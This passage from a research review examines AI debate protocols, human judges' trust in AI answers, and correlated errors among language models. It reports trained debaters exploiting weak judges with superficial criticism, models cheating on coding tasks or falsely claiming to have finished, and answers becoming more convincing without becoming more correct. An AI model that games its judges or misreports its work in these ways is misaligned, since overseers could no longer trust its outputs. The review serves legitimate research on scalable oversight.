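The rule defeats any argument that fails when the judge is wrong about a single question. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of such arguments if each step relies on fuzzy human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* similarly argues that since people make mistakes, a result that depends on every answer they give doesn't mean very much. But the rule also defeats sound arguments of this kind, which was Barnes's objection to requiring stability. Alice can still use a long proof if a computer can check the steps, because Bob can rewrite only the judge's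 answers.

### Which questions count towards the share

Irving warns that the protocol is misleading until someone specifies μ, which could describe either the questions people normally receive or the questions trained debaters put to the judge at the leaves. These two sets of questions may be very different.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions, which makes 10,000 wrong answers. If the 1,024 leaves of a debate were chosen at random from the million, the judge would be wrong on about ten, but a debater can choose all 1,024 from the 10,000 that the judge gets wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same danger in research by AI agents, warning that optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

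Bob can still stop a false claim from winning by rewriting answers, but he can now defeat almost any true claim too. With 10,000 rewrites, he can change all 1,024 answers in the debate, so Alice loses however redundant her argument is. To win, she would need an argument that draws on more than 10,000 different questions. Bob can also reject any question that never occurs under μ without using any of his rewrites, so Alice can't rely on unusual questions.

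Bob has much less power if the share is measured over the questions in the debate. If μ gives equal weight to the 1,024 leaves, he can rewrite only ten answers, and a majority vote over the leaves easily tolerates ten errors. But the judge must then be right on 99% of the questions the debaters choose. Those questions may change during training, so the judge's earlier test results may no longer apply.

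Developers can run trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but the distribution of ordinary questions may be unknown. Whichever distribution is chosen as μ, the judge's accuracy remains an assumption.

### A frozen copy of Bob

Even if everyone agrees on μ, Bob can't write down his set of rejected questions. If questions are 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and he would have to mark each one as accepted or rejected.

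Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. After Bob sees the question under debate, the protocol saves a copy of him, called Cliff. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, the protocol goes back to this saved copy and asks whether he rejects that question. If Cliff rejects it, Bob chooses the answer.

To check that Cliff doesn't reject too many questions, the protocol draws questions from μ and asks him about each one. In a sample of 10,000, a Cliff who rejects 1% of questions would reject about 100, and one who rejects 2% would reject about 200. The standard deviations of these counts are about 10 and 14, so the two are easy to tell apart. The human judge doesn't have to answer any of the sampled questions.

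Cliff has to decide in advance which answers he would rewrite anywhere in the argument. A debater with unlimited computing power could work this out, but a real model probably couldn't. Irving suggests building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how, because the same question can come up in different branches. Suppose Bob can reject four questions and allots two to each half of the tree. If a question comes up in both halves, he might reject it in one and accept it in the other, which would give it two different answers.

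Limits on computing power also weaken the guarantee. Irving notes that debaters with such limits can account only for sets of errors they can describe efficiently. People's mistakes may not be that easy to describe, in which case Bob couldn't correct all of them and a false claim could win. Irving thinks it may still be possible to prove something useful for these debaters, but he isn't confident.

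### Choosing the allowance

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions a judge would face have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as giving a team of experts more time. If they also know μ, which he says is hard, they can compare these answers with the judge's and learn something about ε. The comparison misses any error that the judge and the experts share. If the judge is wrong on 3% of questions and the experts make the same mistake on two-thirds of those, the measured error rate is 1%.

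Confirming a low error rate also takes many questions. A judge would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake to give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%.

His other suggestion is for developers to raise ε until the system stops making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. He admits this option "isn't amazing". It finds roughly the largest ε that keeps the system useful, but the judge's error rate could be higher. If progress stops when ε reaches 0.5% and the judge is wrong on 2% of questions, the protocol no longer guarantees that false claims lose.

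Dai also doubted that many questions have arguments robust enough to survive. Dai imagined a debate about whether one particular program eventually stops, with the human judge replaced by an oracle that can answer this for every program, which no algorithm can do. If Alice can't prove the answer herself, she has to rely on the oracle. But Bob can reject every question relevant to that program, because they are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs.

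Dai's objection assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question under debate, which the snapshot procedure allows. Irving's reply doesn't address the example. Making Bob choose one set before he sees any question would help. In the example with a million ordinary questions, his 10,000 rewrites would then cover all the leaves of only nine debates with separate questions. He could still correct the judge's real errors, since those don't depend on which claim is under debate. But Cliff would have even more to work out in advance.

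### Judges who trust an AI's answer

How useful this is depends on what kinds of mistakes people make. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, argued that tired or hurried people make mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied the errors people make when evaluating an AI system they expect to be right.

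The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. The researchers told them only that the AI was right most of the time, but not always. Half of the participants also saw a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final probability.

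The research lists didn't help. Participants with the lists were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Both groups did slightly worse than they would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took their failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The same happened among the 39 participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The research still helped somewhat, because participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

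A preliminary experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same work, shows more clearly that the errors weren't random. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, chosen so that the model's initial answer was right on three and wrong on one. Participants were right 71% of the time overall. When the model's initial answer was wrong, they were right in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%, which implies about 82% when it was right. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's answer, both figures would have been close to 71%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation.

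In the main experiment, people also tended to be wrong about the same questions. Their confidence in the correct answer varied about three times as much between questions as between participants. A majority vote among these judges would therefore probably leave many errors uncorrected. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing an AI answer, were right 73% of the time, about the same as in the main experiment, but their scores varied much more. Two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored lower than almost all of them. Ten people are too few to show much, but a wider spread is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answers had made the other participants' errors more alike.

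These errors favoured whatever the AI had said, although nobody had chosen the questions to exploit that tendency. In a debate, both sides are AI systems, so a general trust in AI doesn't favour either, but it could favour one side if the judge knows or guesses which answer the system would normally give. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values, and who already trusts the model because it is usually right about other things.

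Showing people both sides may help. In the preliminary experiment, the half of participants who first read the model's arguments for each answer were more accurate than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several rounds, and they caution that expert judges or easier questions might give different results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries and reached the more hopeful conclusion in its title.

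UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on systematic human error, proposes studying whether judges do better when they discuss their answers, take more time, or have their answers weighted by confidence. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that confidence would give some indication of whether an answer is right, but also that doing more research can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

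An accuracy of about 74% would put ε at about 26% for questions like these. An honest Alice would have to survive wrong answers to as many as 52% of the questions. She could still lose even if the true answer to every question supported her claim and the claim needed only a majority of them. The researchers chose these questions to be hard for people without specialist knowledge, though, and the leaves of an argument tree are supposed to be much easier to judge.

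## Measurements of shared and learned errors in language models

People can't judge the many thousands of debates that training requires, so language models would debate and also do most of the judging. If the judge and the opponent tend to make the same errors as the debater, they will miss many of its mistakes. Researchers can measure how much models' errors overlap by giving many models the same questions with known answers. They can also train a debater against a judge and see which of the judge's weaknesses the debater learns to exploit.

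### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Tests of this kind are older than language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, every version runs on the same input, and a vote among the outputs decides the result. Like von Neumann's majority gates, the vote works well only if failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

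Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

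Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such cases. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Programs from different universities failed together too. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed on the same input. Version 20 and version 3, also from Virginia, both failed on 325 inputs. A vote among versions 3, 8 and 20 would therefore have had no correct majority on at least 325 inputs, two more than version 8 would get wrong if used alone.

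Programs that shared a mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Two other programs missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. One failed 231 times because of this and the other 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

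About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, checking a set of programs would make each one more reliable but leave their remaining errors more correlated.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other programs. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The inputs were random, so the experiment shows how much failures can coincide when nobody is trying to cause this.

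### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to language models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than chance.

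More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues estimate that on HELM, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average do so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds about five points, and sharing a basic architecture adds nearly eight.

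These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts three-quarters of the models that miss a question, and the other two split the rest equally, two of those models choosing independently will agree 59% of the time. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing how often each pair of models gives matching wrong answers with how often other models do so on the same question. For a panel of judges, though, a shared wrong answer does the same harm whether it comes from the question or from similar training.

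*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the answers. On one question, all 37 models picked the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did.

### Wrong on the same questions

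How often two models match when both are wrong doesn't show how often both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that covers both. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

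A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a slight preference for an answer counts differently from certainty.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and always give a single definite answer. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer 81% of the time and on a wrong one 0.3% of the time, for a chance agreement of 81.3%. The table compares two ways their errors could overlap. The last column shows what would happen if one model judged the other and accepted any answer that matched its own.

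| Where the two models err | Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both err | CAPA | Wrong answers the judge accepts, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On unrelated questions | 1% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| On the same questions | 10% | 60% | 0.79 | 6% |

Kim and colleagues' measure is 60% in both rows, but the judge misses ten times as many errors in the second row. When a judge can only rule a step true or false, two wrong rulings always match, so the overlap between the questions matters even more.

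Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even after adjusting for chance agreement. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A judge from a different company can therefore still be biased towards a debater that makes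 the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues didn't study debate, where an opponent might point out the mistake. But an opponent that is a copy of the same model starts with the same blind spots.

### What a panel of models adds

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether combining models helps by asking 15 models legal questions and taking the majority answer. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right 80% of the time, would have given a correct majority on 99.6% of questions.

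*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of models judging which of two responses was better. On RewardBench, a standard test of this task, leading commercial models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to about two independent judges, according to the formula for the effective number of votes.

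The correlation between leading commercial models and models with publicly available weights was only 0.07. This favors a mixed panel, but the models with public weights were less accurate, and the paper notes that more independent evidence doesn't always produce the best majority vote. For example, if a judge with a 5% error rate votes with two independent judges who are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 11% of the time.

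*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities to roughly the nearest power of ten. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered independently around its average, but the models' averages were wrong in similar ways. Across questions, the average errors of two models typically had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by methods less sensitive to extreme values.

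Holland and colleagues' assumption that repeated answers are independent therefore looks realistic for these models. But the answer a model usually gives may still be wrong, and asking a second model does little to remove such errors.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't share a mistake. If two forecasters both correctly give every event in a set a 30% chance, their errors will be perfectly correlated, because both are surprised by the same events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap between models and people is better evidence of shared judgement than the 0.77 alone, although the human figures come from a different study.

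There is also less evidence that errors on different questions are linked. If a model misunderstands a concept, it should get several questions about that concept wrong. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such patterns and found none when a model answered each question independently. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond differences in general ability came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After a correction for this, the remaining effect was marginal.

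Ali's result doesn't contradict the others, which compare different models on the same question. But it means that multiple-choice tests provide little support for assuming that a single blind spot lies behind many steps of an argument. All of these studies measure mistakes that models make when nobody is steering them towards a particular mistake. They show that a debater would have shared errors to exploit, but not whether training would lead it to find them.

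### Why training might leave the errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at UK AISI, gives the fullest argument that training would make AI mistakes harder to catch. The paper is about AI agents that research how to make the next generation of AI safe. The researchers expect these agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than people's, even assuming the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the work.

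Their first reason is optimisation pressure, since training on human approval also rewards mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes. Reviewers catch 90% of the 90 obvious ones and 10% of the 10 subtle ones, which leaves nine of each. If training then favours whatever passed and the next review catches the same proportions, about one obvious mistake and eight subtle ones will remain. Subtle mistakes will then make up 90% of the remaining nine, up from 10% of the original 100.

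The other three reasons don't depend on optimisation. Agents may make mistakes unlike the human ones reviewers are used to. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Agents may also rely on arguments that no human can follow. Finally, their work may be more correlated than work by different people, because copies of a model have the same weights and similar training data.

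Correlation between results can make a conclusion misleading even if every result is reported honestly. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but they might do little more than double them if they all rest on one doubtful assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing debate protocols don't handle correlation properly, because they treat the step from subclaims to conclusion as straightforward.

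These arguments are about how future agents will behave. The paper cites developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. These figures show that models sometimes present failure as success, but they can't be used to measure how many errors reviewers miss, because they include only cases that someone detected.

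*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a more direct measurement. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school-level maths problems by rewarding answers accepted by a model judge that did not see the correct answers. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. So at least 52% of all answers were wrong but accepted at the start, and at least 74% were by the end.

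Such results can depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier paper claimed that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the ICLR machine-learning conference's blog series, reports an attempt to repeat one of that paper's experiments. When the researchers made the set-up more realistic, the effect disappeared and training raised accuracy to over 70%. They tested only one setting, so this doesn't rule out the effect in others.

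### Training a prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantees for prover-estimator debate assume that both debaters play nearly optimally, which leaves open whether training can produce such debaters. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) investigates this question using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.

The prover defended the claim that a particular answer was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the judge and decided the last subclaim by majority over several checks. Both debaters began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The baseline ran the same debaters, without any training, on 300 questions.

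Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (counted as 0 or 1). An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also showed no steady learning.

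In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%. A prover has to be able to produce a coherent chain of reasoning before it can hide a flaw in one.

Guan and Hou's experiment can't settle whether the failure is structural, as they argue, or just a matter of scale. They trained the smallest model for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only once every five rounds, or about 20 times at most. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. Their abstract says that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover updated so few times is poor evidence for that. The experiment shows that this training method failed with small models, but it didn't test what capable debaters would do under the same rules.

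### Better answers and a misled judge

Training has worked better in simpler kinds of debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first case in which training models to win debates made a judge's verdicts more accurate. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether debate training improves the answers themselves.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model supplies the reward. Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a model judge decides whether Alice is right. In the baseline, the judge sees only Alice's solution.

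When trained without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Alice's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. With Bob, Alice's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training with the correct answers. For example, if those were 60% and 80%, debate would reach 69%.

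Bob also learned to exploit the judge. He pointed out real mistakes but added emphatic and superficial appeals. In early runs that didn't limit the visible length of his criticism, Alice's accuracy collapsed. Bob speaks after Alice and can adapt to her solution, while she has to write one that will survive any criticism he chooses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that limiting his output might also prevent him from explaining a real flaw.

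Bob is allowed to lie because developers would keep only Alice's first answer once training ends. His job is to challenge that answer as strongly as possible. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the exchange is meant to help a judge reach the right verdict.

A smaller set of experiments, reported in July 2026, shows how these aims can diverge. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed solutions to difficult competition problems, another copy criticised them, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the debates. The researchers compared debate training with training on the correct answers, which they expected to perform best, and with training a lone proposer on the judge's verdicts, which they expected to perform worst.

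Proposals became more accurate in every run, and debate training fell between the floor and the ceiling. But in the longer form of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack every proposal harshly, whether or not it contained a mistake. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' model, the same problem developed more slowly, and the training methods produced similar results.

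Proposals can improve while verdicts get worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. It rejects four out of five correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as an incorrect one to earn a reward. Such a judge might be acceptable to developers who want better answers, but it is too unreliable for anyone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

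The July results come from a single random seed for each setup, and the researchers had refined the debate prompts more than those for the lone proposer. They describe the results as signs of life and don't claim that debate is better. Like the DeepMind experiments, these runs show how debaters adapt to particular judges on problems with known answers, but not what would happen on research questions where nobody can check the answer.

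Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested untrained debaters on code, logic and maths. Debate helped more than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In the successful pairings they list, such as Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, the debater and judge come from the same model family. Related models often share errors, so both may overlook the same mistakes.

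### Obfuscated arguments in trained debaters

No published experiment seems to have measured how often trained debaters produce obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou set out to study the problem but say they didn't measure it. Their debates were too shallow for the long chains of dependent subclaims in which a debater could hide a flaw. The DeepMind and July experiments used maths solutions short enough for a critic to read in full. Their critics learned tricks that worked on the judge and didn't depend on the opponent being unable to find a flaw.

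Most debate experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, so a judge who rejects a wrong solution because of a false criticism would count as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that make it possible to check the judge's reason as well. They contain long solutions in medicine, maths, science, coding and other subjects, and experts have marked or described the errors in many of the flawed ones. One coding test uses arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about its errors.

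With such data, researchers could measure how often a trained critic wins by finding the actual flaw. That would distinguish useful criticism from manipulation of the judge, but it would not test obfuscation directly, because experts were able to find these flaws. A direct test would need false arguments whose flaws the researchers know but the debaters can't find, alongside honest arguments that look equally complicated. Researchers could show that training produces obfuscation only if the trained debater created such false arguments itself, more often than it did before training.
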